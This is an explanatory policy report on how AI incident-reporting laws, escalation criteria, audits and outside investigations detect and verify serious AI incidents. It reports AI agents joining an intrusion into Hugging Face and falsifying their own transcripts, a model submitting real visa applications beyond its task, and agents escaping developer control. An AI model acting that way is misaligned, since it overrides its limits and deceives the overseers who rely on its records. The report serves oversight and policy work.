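A reporting duty that depends on what the developer has discovered can also discourage it from looking. A developer that studies an incident carefully may find evidence of deception and have to report it, while one that only repairs the server may never learn enough to have to report anything. The rule does not give a company an additional reason to investigate, though it has other reasons, including its own security.

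New York and Illinois reduce the problem by requiring only a reasonable belief, though the developer must still have grounds to believe that every element is present. The EU Code helps more because it lets the developer report a suspected causal link and list what it doesn't know. In New York, the state office may also consider requiring further information after a critical safety incident (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429*, 2026).

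In response to the criticism, a spokesperson for California's Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Some limit makes sense because criminals attack technology companies constantly, and an agency that received a report of every attack could miss the few that reveal a new danger from AI.

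But in the July intrusion, the attackers were the AI company's own agents. A rule limited to such cases would produce far fewer reports than one covering ordinary criminals' attacks on AI companies. Mission Local reports that SB 53 also failed to cover incidents disclosed later, in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the OpenAI incident. OpenAI opposed that bill but has since called for a stronger SB 53.

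### Ten incidents and eight criteria

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) studied the wider problem of deciding which AI incidents deserve a government's attention. They reviewed AI laws and the reporting rules used in public health, finance, aviation and other fields, then reduced 27 possible considerations to eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order.

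1. Whether AI helped to cause the incident, and how confident the assessor is.
2. Whether existing law excludes the incident, as with some military uses.
3. Whether it involved help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of weights, or loss of developer control. Any of these leads to immediate escalation, even without confirmed harm.
4. Whether it shares a root cause with other recent incidents. If so, the assessor considers them as a group.
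5. What kind of harm occurred, and whether it was severe or catastrophic, the top two levels of a five-level scale.
6. Whether containing it requires international coordination.
7. Whether permanent damage in one country affects others.
8. Whether it was a *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not, and revealed a weakness that also exists elsewhere.

The possible results are "escalate" (the incident needs an international response), "alert" (governments should share information or offer help), and "discard". An incident can be serious within one country and still end in "discard". Gomez and colleagues applied the criteria to ten incidents and then varied the details of each to see when the result would change.

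| Incident | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| State-sponsored hackers used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage | Escalate | Met a condition for immediate escalation |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexual images of people without consent | Escalate | Severe when considered as a group |
| Chatbot users in several countries suffered psychological harm | Escalate | Severe when considered as a group |
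| Russian military intelligence funded AI-written fake news | Escalate | A cross-border pattern with lasting effects |
| A pro-Kremlin network planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate | A cross-border pattern with lasting effects |
| Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, left a database exposed | Alert | Little actual harm, but a serious near miss |
| An AI coding agent publicly targeted a software maintainer | Alert | A sign of wider risk without severe harm |
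| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard | No confirmed AI involvement |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard | Outside the scope of the rules |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard | AI was not a cause of the attack |

The framework worked best on sudden, severe events in which the AI's role was clear, such as the espionage campaign. Its results were much less certain for harm that built up gradually. Gomez and colleagues report that neither the Grok images nor the psychological harm reached the "severe" level in any single category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both reached the level below it in several categories, but the scale had no rule for combining categories. Two of the five escalations therefore depended heavily on how the researchers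 chose to group the harm.

They explain that reporting rules depend on three layers: data, which is limited to what someone can detect; definitions of what counts as an incident and how to measure its harm; and the trigger itself. Rewording the trigger will not fix problems with the data or definitions. For example, if nobody collects data on psychological harm, officials have little basis for defining a serious case, and without a definition they cannot choose a threshold.

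Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that cause laws to miss incidents. The first is requiring confirmed harm even when the danger is visible earlier, as SB 53 does with stolen weights. They quote the law's whistleblower chapter, which counts property damage, but the reporting duty does not count it, so the gap is slightly larger than they describe.

The second pattern is assessing every incident separately, which can hide a large total. The third is using legal thresholds that nobody can test in practice. To apply the AI Act's fundamental rights category, a developer would have to list the relevant obligations, decide what would breach each one, and work out how each breach would appear in its data. SB 53's numerical thresholds are easy to test, but they exclude many serious events. Gomez and colleagues give the example of a breach that affects 10,000 users and causes documented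 psychological harm but stays below both the casualty and damage thresholds.

The last pattern is treating continuous harm as a series of separate events. If hundreds of thousands of people suffer a low level of harm every week, no incident begins on a particular day. A rule that waits for a distinct event would never apply, while one based on the presence of harm would always apply and officials would soon ignore it. Gomez and colleagues would instead base the trigger on an abnormal change in how common or severe the harm is.

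The study has clear limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. The ten incidents cannot represent every kind of AI risk, and other assessors might have classified some of them differently. The legal analysis covers the rules as they stood in April 2026. The researchers tested their own framework rather than asking lawyers to apply SB 53 and the AI Act to all ten cases, so the results do not measure how often those laws miss incidents. The study is more convincing on the four patterns, because the evidence for them comes mainly from the legal texts, which anyone can check.

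### Weapons advice with an unknown outcome

The developer sees the dangerous event and other people see the harm, so nobody sees both. Gomez and colleagues call this problem *detection asymmetry*, and better definitions cannot fix it.

Suppose that in March a model gives a user correct, detailed advice on making a poison. The developer's monitor finds the conversation, and the developer closes the account. In June, a hospital in another country treats several poisoned patients, one of whom dies. The police find a home laboratory but not the conversation. The developer doesn't know that anyone used the advice, and the doctors and police have no reason to contact the developer.

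SB 53 would not require the developer to report the March conversation, because none of the four categories covers weapons advice until catastrophic harm follows, and one death would not meet that threshold. The EU Code's ten-day rule for deaths could apply, but only once the developer learned of the death and suspected a link. To make this more likely, the Code requires signatories to review police and media reports, social media and incident databases. But a news story about an unexplained poisoning may not contain anything the developer could match to a particular account.

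The developer has the earliest evidence of an incident but, as Gomez and colleagues argue, the least reason to report it. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. That may reassure some companies, but a report could still attract regulators, journalists and lawsuits.

Gomez and colleagues would escalate a case of weapons assistance immediately when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the advice and its result. They compare this with the World Health Organization's rules, which require a country to report any case of smallpox without waiting to see whether it spreads.

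Even so, the alleged ricin plot did not qualify under their framework, because the first criterion is causation and the police had a suspect but no confirmed evidence that AI had helped. The rule for immediate escalation works if the developer starts the process with a transcript, but if the police start it with a suspect, the assessment can end before it reaches that rule.

In other cases, the developer doesn't see the dangerous event either. National intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered the Russian influence campaigns in the study. Gomez and colleagues conclude that even the combined records of all AI developers would not have revealed the pattern.

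### Harm that builds up and uncertain causes

At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour. Gomez and colleagues judged that a single image might rate two or three on their severity scale, while the total reached four or five. Someone who reviewed each complaint separately could make a reasonable decision every time and never escalate. That reviewer would need the platform's production figures and a rule for adding the images together to see the total.

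For psychological harm, someone also has to judge whether the AI caused it. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Many of them would have had these problems without ChatGPT. The usual legal test, called the "but for" test, is whether the harm would have happened without the AI, and it is rarely possible to tell that from one person's conversations.

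Suppose that 5,000 of those 500,000 people would need hospital treatment in a year anyway, and that chatbot use raises the number to 6,000. The chatbot has caused 1,000 of these cases, but with no other information, the chance that it caused any particular one is only one in six. A doctor or lawyer who examined each case separately could conclude every time that the chatbot probably wasn't responsible. To detect the increase, a researcher would need a comparable group who did not use the chatbot, and the developer's records do not contain one.

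Developers also use different measures. Anthropic studied 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found severe "disempowerment potential" in fewer than one in 1,000, though the rate rose between late 2024 and late 2025. That category overlaps with OpenAI's risk factors but isn't the same, so a regulator could not add or compare the two companies' figures.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) already requires financial companies to combine computer failures that have the same root cause when judging whether they exceed its thresholds, which include 100,000 affected clients, 24 hours of disruption and €100,000 in costs. If the same faulty software causes five failures that cost a bank €30,000 each, none exceeds the cost threshold alone, but the total of €150,000 does.

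SB 53 has no equivalent, and its catastrophic threshold applies to "a single incident". If criminals used a model in 60 attacks that each caused $20 million of damage, the total would be $1.2 billion. That would exceed the threshold only if the attacks counted as one incident, and SB 53 does not specify whether they would. The EU Code allows a developer to put several similar serious incidents in one report, but each must be serious on its own, so this does not cover smaller incidents that are serious only in total.

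Combining incidents also requires evidence that they share a cause. A bank can often trace several failures to one software update. With AI, the common cause might be a fault in the model, a way around its safeguards that users have shared, or a single group of attackers. If the attackers use models from several companies, each developer sees only part of the pattern.

### The visa forms

In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed an incident that had apparently harmed nobody. According to Hoefer, Anthropic had asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The copy did not load, so the model used the real form on the State Department's live site. It submitted 20 incomplete visa applications during May and August. The department processed none of them and said its systems were never compromised. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government.

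SB 53 almost certainly did not require a report. Nobody died or was injured, and nobody stole the model's weights. The model may have given false information to the State Department, but the law's deception category covers only deception of the developer. It would apply only if the model had also misled Anthropic to get around its controls, in a way that showed materially greater catastrophic risk. The EU Code probably would not require a report either, since incomplete forms that officials never processed are not a cyberattack or a serious harm.

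Later that month, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published voluntary guidance that fits the event much better. It defines a "control incident" as an event in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise human oversight or the operator's limits on its task. Such an event counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also defines a "control near-miss", which stops short of an incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

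Hoefer thinks the visa form case looks like a control incident, which is a reasonable reading, but some facts could change it. If Anthropic told the model to use only the practice form, or tried to block the live site, the model broke a limit. If Anthropic only gave it a broken link, the model may have guessed poorly about what to do next. The guidance also excludes actions that an attacker directed, such as through instructions hidden on a web page. Someone judging the case would therefore need the model's instructions, the pages it read and its network permissions.

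The judge must also decide whether the actions were "significant". One incomplete form probably isn't significant, but twenty are harder to dismiss, especially since the August submissions suggest that nobody had noticed or fixed the problem after those in May.

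## How regulators and outside reviewers get the information

The State Department learned about the visa forms from Anthropic. Other incidents of 2026 also became public without reporting laws. According to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of them from independent researchers, government testers, the AI companies themselves and companies that AI agents had broken into. OpenAI did notify EU authorities of the Hugging Face intrusion, according to GovAI, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation afterwards. Companies decide how, when and what to report, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

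Private facts can leave a developer by at least eight routes. Each gives a different person control over which facts get out.

| Route | What arrives | Who selects it | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published reports | Safety frameworks, test results, risk assessments | The developer | Test the released model; compare later documents |
| Confidential filings | Incident reports, summaries of internal risk | The developer, under headings set by law | Ask for the underlying records |
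| Regulators' demands | Documents, testimony, sometimes access to a model | Officials, if they know what to ask for | Compare the answers with other records; fine false ones |
| Audits | An opinion on the company's controls | The auditor, within an agreed scope | Inspect the auditor's supporting documents |
| Voluntary testing | A model to test, often before release | The developer chooses the version and timing | Repeat the tests on the released model |
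| Invited investigations | Transcripts, interviews | The developer, partly at the reviewer's request | Sample the records for gaps |
| Whistleblowers | Documents or a first-hand account | The employee | Demand the originals |
| Victims | Logs of the damage | The victim | Match them with the developer's records |

### What California's reports contain and who sees them

Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists what the report must include about catastrophic risk: the results of the developer's assessments, the role of any outside evaluators, and the other steps the developer took under its safety framework. A system card that includes this information meets the requirement.

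The developer can redact the published version to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But late amendments exempted good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances, according to a summary by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. A company that honestly misjudges its model therefore probably hasn't broken this rule.

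The confidential filings are the short incident reports and the summaries of risk from internal use. The Office of Emergency Services may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. This list does not include other developers, whose models might have the same fault. Journalists cannot obtain the filings under the state's public records law. From 2027, the office must publish an annual report on incidents, but only with anonymised and aggregated information. If developers file four reports in a year, readers may learn little more than the number of reports.

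New York's officials can ask to see what a developer has redacted from its published framework. In the version of the RAISE Act that the legislature first passed, the developer could then withhold only what federal law required it to. This access matters because the public version of a document may leave out the figure that decides whether a trigger applies, as with Anthropic's August risk report.

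*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a state working group wrote before SB 53 passed, recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Critics think the law requires too little verification. In *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) quotes the working group's warning that tobacco companies distorted public understanding despite the available evidence. ARI argues that without required outside checks, the state may enforce SB 53 only in egregious cases. That seems right for capability and internal-use triggers, because an official who receives only a summary has nothing to compare it with.

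### What officials can demand

The European Commission has the most explicit powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can require a provider to hand over the documentation the provider must keep under the Act, and any other information needed to assess compliance. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of each request, specify the information it requires and set a deadline.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate a model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can do so to assess compliance when the documents are not enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation, and can request access to the model through an API (an interface that lets software send it queries) or other technical means, including source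 code. A provider that refuses, or that gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers have two practical limits. First, a request must specify the information, so officials need some idea of which records exist. In early July, officials in Brussels had no reason to ask for the contents of a software server at OpenAI. Second, the Act's duties apply to models that a provider places on the EU market, so OpenAI could dispute a request about the unreleased prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. A request about GPT-5.6 Sol would be harder to resist.

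SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable right to demand transcripts or test a model. The state's Attorney General can investigate and sue, and the public learned from the complaint against OpenAI that the company had reported losing control of agents more than 80 times. But the complaint came four months after the intrusion, far too late to help anyone decide whether to stop a test.

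### The federal government's requests

Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco* points out that no federal law requires American AI developers to report security incidents or dangerous capabilities to the government, and bills that would require this have stalled in Congress. In September 2026, the American and Chinese presidents agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but the article notes that neither government could count on getting the information from its own companies.

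The White House has relied on voluntary commitments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the agreement that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, a team that checks them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives all their reports. President Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the signatories later agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first board committee review by 31 January 2027. The auditors' findings go to the company's own board, and the accord does not require companies to tell a regulator about incidents.

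In October, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, went further and called disclosing incidents a national security duty, not a voluntary step, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, which relays reporting by Axios. But the task force did not explain how it would check compliance or punish companies that did not report. Hoefer reports that the task force put Emil Michael, a senior official at the Department of War, in charge of designing the process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents.

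A month later, task force officials urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for cybersecurity incidents for 12 months, according to Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg. The officials feared that the threat of regulatory action discouraged companies from sharing important information. Michael was still working with the companies on the reporting protocols.

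The guidance that NIST, the NSA and CISA published on 16 October shows what a useful report could contain. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the guidance's ten practices cover five stages: preparing for an incident, detecting it, responding, recovering and reporting. Under the guidance, developers should assume that agents will often find and exploit weaknesses, set up channels for outsiders to report problems, and use independent auditors. After an incident, as Hoefer describes, they should preserve evidence in logs that are hard to alter, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and write an after-action report. They can share information about incidents and near misses with all three agencies. An official with these records could judge whether most event triggers had been met, whereas California's "short and plain statement" might not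 even identify the model involved. However, the practices are voluntary, so officials will get the best records from developers that were already careful.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can compel companies to provide information. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026) says the agency reportedly sought documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026) says it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The FTC is looking for unfair or deceptive practices, so it may obtain the evidence that a threshold was crossed but have no reason to rule on whether it was. It also has no general duty to publish what it receives.

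The government can also test models, but developers take part voluntarily. Delo puts the annual budget of the main American testing centre, CAISI, at $15 million, compared with nearly $90 million for the UK's AISI. American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, while British developers released one.

### Audits in Illinois and California

From 2028, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers. California has instead regulated the auditors, through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. Both define a covered audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

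Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that from 1 January 2029, only auditors registered with the state may carry out covered audits. They may not have interests that could reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at the client within the past 12 months. Each report must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations, and state whether the company followed its own safety standards. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so a later investigator would have records to inspect.

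SB 813 adds a voluntary tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations", which must show expertise in assessing AI risk. Neither law requires a developer to commission an audit, but developers have a legal incentive to do so. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, whether the company had such an audit is relevant, though not conclusive.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that industry cannot be left to "grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua.

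An audit of a company's controls doesn't establish whether a trigger has been met. An auditor might find that Anthropic's experts drafted the August risk report, that the right executives approved it and that the board received it, even if the company's research was moving twice as fast as before. To determine whether research had sped up that much, the auditor would need the benchmark data and the authority to question how Anthropic had interpreted its own threshold.

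Newsom seems to have wanted more than the two laws provide. On 18 September he ordered the state's Government Operations Agency to bring forward parts of the scheme, including the opening of the auditors' registry, for which Mondaq gives two different new dates, 1 May and 1 December 2027. The agency also had until 16 November to advise him on placing auditors inside AI companies, having them verify risk assessments, and extending incident reports to cover more losses of control.

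### The terms of the METR and Redwood investigation

METR and Redwood Research's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion gave outsiders more information than any law had required. Its terms also show how a developer can influence an inquiry without falsifying anything.

OpenAI set the period in scope as 26 June to 13 July. That left out most of the earlier warnings and the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions:

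1. Which models took part, and were they in internal use or only being tested?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. How did they work together?
7. Did the hacking test itself contribute to their behaviour?

The first six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. Wijk and colleagues list three other topics from METR's proposal that the agreement excluded: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. The effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs were also out of scope.

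The excluded topics matter a great deal for escalation because California's deception category depends on whether an incident shows materially increased catastrophic risk. To judge that, an assessor would most want to know whether similar agents might do something worse. The investigators could establish that some agents had falsified records, but the agreement kept them from investigating the hardest part of the legal test to meet.

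The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems directly or query the main model, which OpenAI had shut down and encrypted.

The public would have learned much less if the investigators had made only the single two-day visit initially planned. During the second visit, they tried to trace 15 messages about the attack and found the senders of only three in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with about 300 messages and concluded that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity. It then invited the team back and supplied a far more complete set. The investigators learned only on this third visit that agents had successfully falsified entries in their own transcripts, the finding that bears most directly on deception.

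OpenAI deserves credit for checking the gap and filling it, but that outcome depended on its goodwill and the investigators' persistence. The investigators had already asked for broader data on 3 August, in a proposal they called optional. OpenAI chose to continue with the existing data because assembling everything would have taken much longer, and the investigators had said they were willing to publish with a warning about what might be missing.

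OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The investigators' private report had more than 100 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the published version to 30 for intellectual property reasons, so the investigators paraphrased others. According to a statement at the front, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where noted. Such a statement is useful because readers who cannot see the redacted material can still learn whether the reviewers think it matters.

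OpenAI commented on several drafts of the investigators' report and used the findings in its own. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before both came out on 26 August, and checking it was outside their remit. This may be why the two reports appear to conflict on whether falsified entries reached the logs.

Wijk and colleagues think the exercise set "an excellent precedent". They also acknowledge that they were aware a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and that this influenced some of their judgement calls while drafting and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions. METR took no payment beyond the free computing credit.

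Critics replied that such an investigation was not independent, because the company had chosen the dates, controlled the redactions and would decide whether to invite the same people again. Some wanted investigators to have access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes without the airline's permission.

The finding that 700 of OpenAI's agents knowingly joined an attack is some evidence that the report is not a whitewash. The critics have a stronger case about what the investigators could not ask. The report is good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but it cannot support any claim that the company's safeguards were adequate or that the intrusion was an isolated case. The investigators also do not identify the judgement calls they had in mind, so readers cannot tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter.

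### What each level of access allows a reviewer to conclude

| Access | What a reviewer can do | What this can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the released model | Ask questions and score the answers | That the model has an ability; a failure may only reflect its safeguards |
| Queries with safeguards off and the reasoning visible | Test the model's full ability and look for cheating or deliberate failure | Better grounds for ruling out an ability |
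| Transcripts, internal documents and interviews | Reconstruct events and see how staff judged them | What happened and who knew, if the records are complete |
| Further training of the model, or its weights | Remove refusals, train for a particular skill, study the model's internal workings | The strongest grounds for ruling out an ability |

Reviewers have known for years that they need more than ordinary queries to judge a model. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* quotes an early evaluation of GPT-4 by ARC, the research organisation from which METR grew. ARC wrote that it could not reliably judge the released model's risky abilities without testing and fine-tuning the final version. An attacker with a stolen copy could also fine-tune it.

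More access of one kind does not make up for a lack of another. At OpenAI, METR had over a thousand transcripts but could not run the main model, so it could describe what the agents had done but not test what would have stopped them. A customer can run the model but has no records. The researchers who studied Mythos 5 had both, which allowed them to find that an explicit instruction not to attack made a big difference.

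The access a reviewer needs depends on the trigger. Checking a compute figure requires the training logs but no access to the model. Checking Anthropic's threshold for automated research requires unreleased benchmark scores, budgets and interviews, and the weights would be of little help. For an incident, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs. METR thinks this could take weeks or months, so it suggests a narrower inquiry first to establish the basic facts.

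Handing over the weights carries the greatest risk, because anyone who steals the reviewers' copy gets the whole model. A developer can avoid this by letting reviewers train and test the model on the company's own computers. The reviewers then need a way to confirm that they are working with the right version. They could use a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, which changes if the file changes. If the developer recorded the hash when training ended, the reviewers could compare it with the hash of the model they are testing.

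### Evaluators who work inside the company

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees access comparable to what its own risk assessment staff have. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the six have company hardware, office space and internal tools. METR can publish assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without prior approval. Anthropic can remove only limited categories of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture.

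UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, adds that METR is allowed to describe what kind of material Anthropic removed and say whether it agrees with the removal. Anthropic also encourages its employees to share information with the team as they would with colleagues. Evaluators in a middle tier receive less information but can still publish without permission. In the lowest tier, organisations such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish the results.

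These terms remove several weaknesses of the OpenAI investigation. METR does not have to wait for an incident or rely on a sample the company chose, and an employee can mention a problem that nobody thought to ask about. The terms of each study still matter. METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating continued until 29 October, two weeks after the announcement, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public from it.

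Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators keep permanent examiners inside the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that the comparison works against Anthropic, because large banks get teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects six people to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security calls the access "exactly the type of oversight and transparency people have been asking for". Both are right, since six well-informed people can investigate a few important questions thoroughly but cannot vouch for what they did not have time to read. Bank examiners also have legal authority, whereas METR has access only as long as Anthropic allows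 it.

Evaluators can also have financial ties to the companies they assess. Before the METR announcement, Anthropic had named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. California's new rules might disqualify an auditor with such ties, but they apply only to covered audits.

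People with the right skills are also scarce, and they move between the organizations that check one another. Of the people who worked on *Trust but Verify* with Ziosi, one now works at California's Office of Emergency Services, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI. Such moves bring expertise to both the state and the companies it oversees.

### Whistleblowers and victims

An employee can reveal a fact that the company has decided not to report. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give the person who made the report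 monthly updates on the company's response.

California's whistleblower law may not cover the job of an engineer who stumbles on a problem. Late amendments removed contractors from its coverage, according to the California Assembly committee's summary, although outside testers and temporary staff often see evidence that permanent employees do not. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive extends to breaches of the AI Act.

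A whistleblower's account is usually incomplete, and the person may have misunderstood what they saw or have a grievance. The account is often most useful for identifying which records officials should demand. An employee who had seen the agents' message board in May could have given a regulator the name of the server. The regulator could then have requested the server's contents, which would have been stronger evidence than the employee's memory.

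Victims can report what happened without the developer's permission. Hugging Face announced its breach on 16 July, five days before OpenAI admitted responsibility. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to give the public a way to report critical safety incidents, so a company like Hugging Face could go to the state as well as the press. But a victim has to notice the harm first. The Philadelphia police did not know that an AI model had sent a false tip they received until Anthropic told them.

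### Reasons for secrecy and how reviewers can work around them

Developers have good reasons to withhold some of this information. Details of training methods could help competitors and, when the trigger concerns faster AI research, could also speed up the race that worries outsiders. Transcripts of a successful attack may contain working exploits and stolen passwords. A full account of a biological test could show an attacker which steps models help with most. Giving more people access also increases the risk of a leak.

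Most of these are reasons not to publish, and they apply less to showing the information to an official or reviewer who must keep it confidential. The AI Act requires the Commission to protect trade secrets and source code. Reviewers can work on the developer's premises and leave the data there, as METR and Redwood Research did. Officials may still handle secrets badly, so a regulator that wants transcripts containing exploits needs security comparable to the developer's.

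Legal liability is harder to work around. Hoefer notes that a candid report of what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. The task force's proposed limits on liability would make companies less afraid to report, but might also reduce the penalty for carelessness. One compromise is to bar prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence while still letting them prove the same facts from the original logs.

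A reviewer who has seen the full document can judge whether the company redacted too much. METR compared the complete and public versions of a 2025 Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage, in which a model secretly undermines its developer. It found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked. METR (2026) did the same for Claude Opus 4.6, assessing Anthropic's redactions against four criteria.

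This check works only for passages that the company wrote and then removed. Anthropic did not ask METR to comment on any specific redactions in its February 2026 section on automated research, but that section relied heavily on evidence readers could not see. METR had seen some of that evidence through other work with the company, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

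## Deciding when information is incomplete

Whoever judges a trigger will often run out of time before the facts are complete, and waiting for more of them is itself a decision not to act. There are two ways to get it wrong. A false alarm means escalating when the model has not reached the threshold, and a miss means failing to escalate when it has. Let p be the probability that the model has reached the threshold, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Escalating has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and not escalating has an expected cost of p × M. Escalating is therefore the cheaper choice when:

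p > F / (F + M)

Suppose a miss would be 20 times as bad as a false alarm. The line for escalating is then 1/21, or about 4.8%. In the earlier capability test example, a model that failed still had a 2.6% chance of having the capability if the elicitation was good, and an 11.6% chance if it was weak. Under the rule, the developer should go ahead after a failed test if the elicitation was good and escalate if it was weak.

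The developer could also keep testing. If the model failed two more weak tests with independent errors, the 11.6% would fall to about 3.5%, below the threshold. But repeated tests often share errors, so better elicitation is a safer way to get below it.

### Why people disagree about the costs

The rule requires a well-founded value for p. The 2.6% came from combining a test result with experts' initial estimate of 20%. If the experts had started at 40%, the same favorable result would have left a 6.6% chance, and the developer would have needed to escalate.

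The rule also assumes that escalating prevents all of the harm, but M should count only the loss that escalation would avoid. If the planned safeguards would prevent only a quarter of the loss, M falls from 20 times F to five times F and the line rises to about 17%. The developer with the weak test could then go ahead. That would be a bad reason to do nothing, because the calculation considered only the planned safeguards, and a pause might prevent far more of the harm.

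F and M are harder to agree on than p. A false alarm can make a developer lose weeks of revenue and its lead over competitors. It can also hurt users, such as software maintainers who would have used the model to find flaws before attackers did. A miss may cause a kind of catastrophe that has never happened, in which case nobody can calculate the harm from past losses.

The two costs also fall on different people. A developer that expected to bear only a tenth of the cost of a miss would treat M as twice F and wait until p reached 33%. An official who put M at 1,000 times F would escalate at 0.1%, and so would escalate even after the well-elicited test. The developer and the official could therefore reach opposite decisions even if they agreed about every test result.

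F also depends on what escalation involves. Pausing a training run unnecessarily may waste millions of dollars, while an unnecessary email to a regulator wastes an hour. A good set of rules can therefore call for actions like the email on weak evidence and reserve actions like the pause for stronger evidence.

### Treating a threshold as met until someone rules it out

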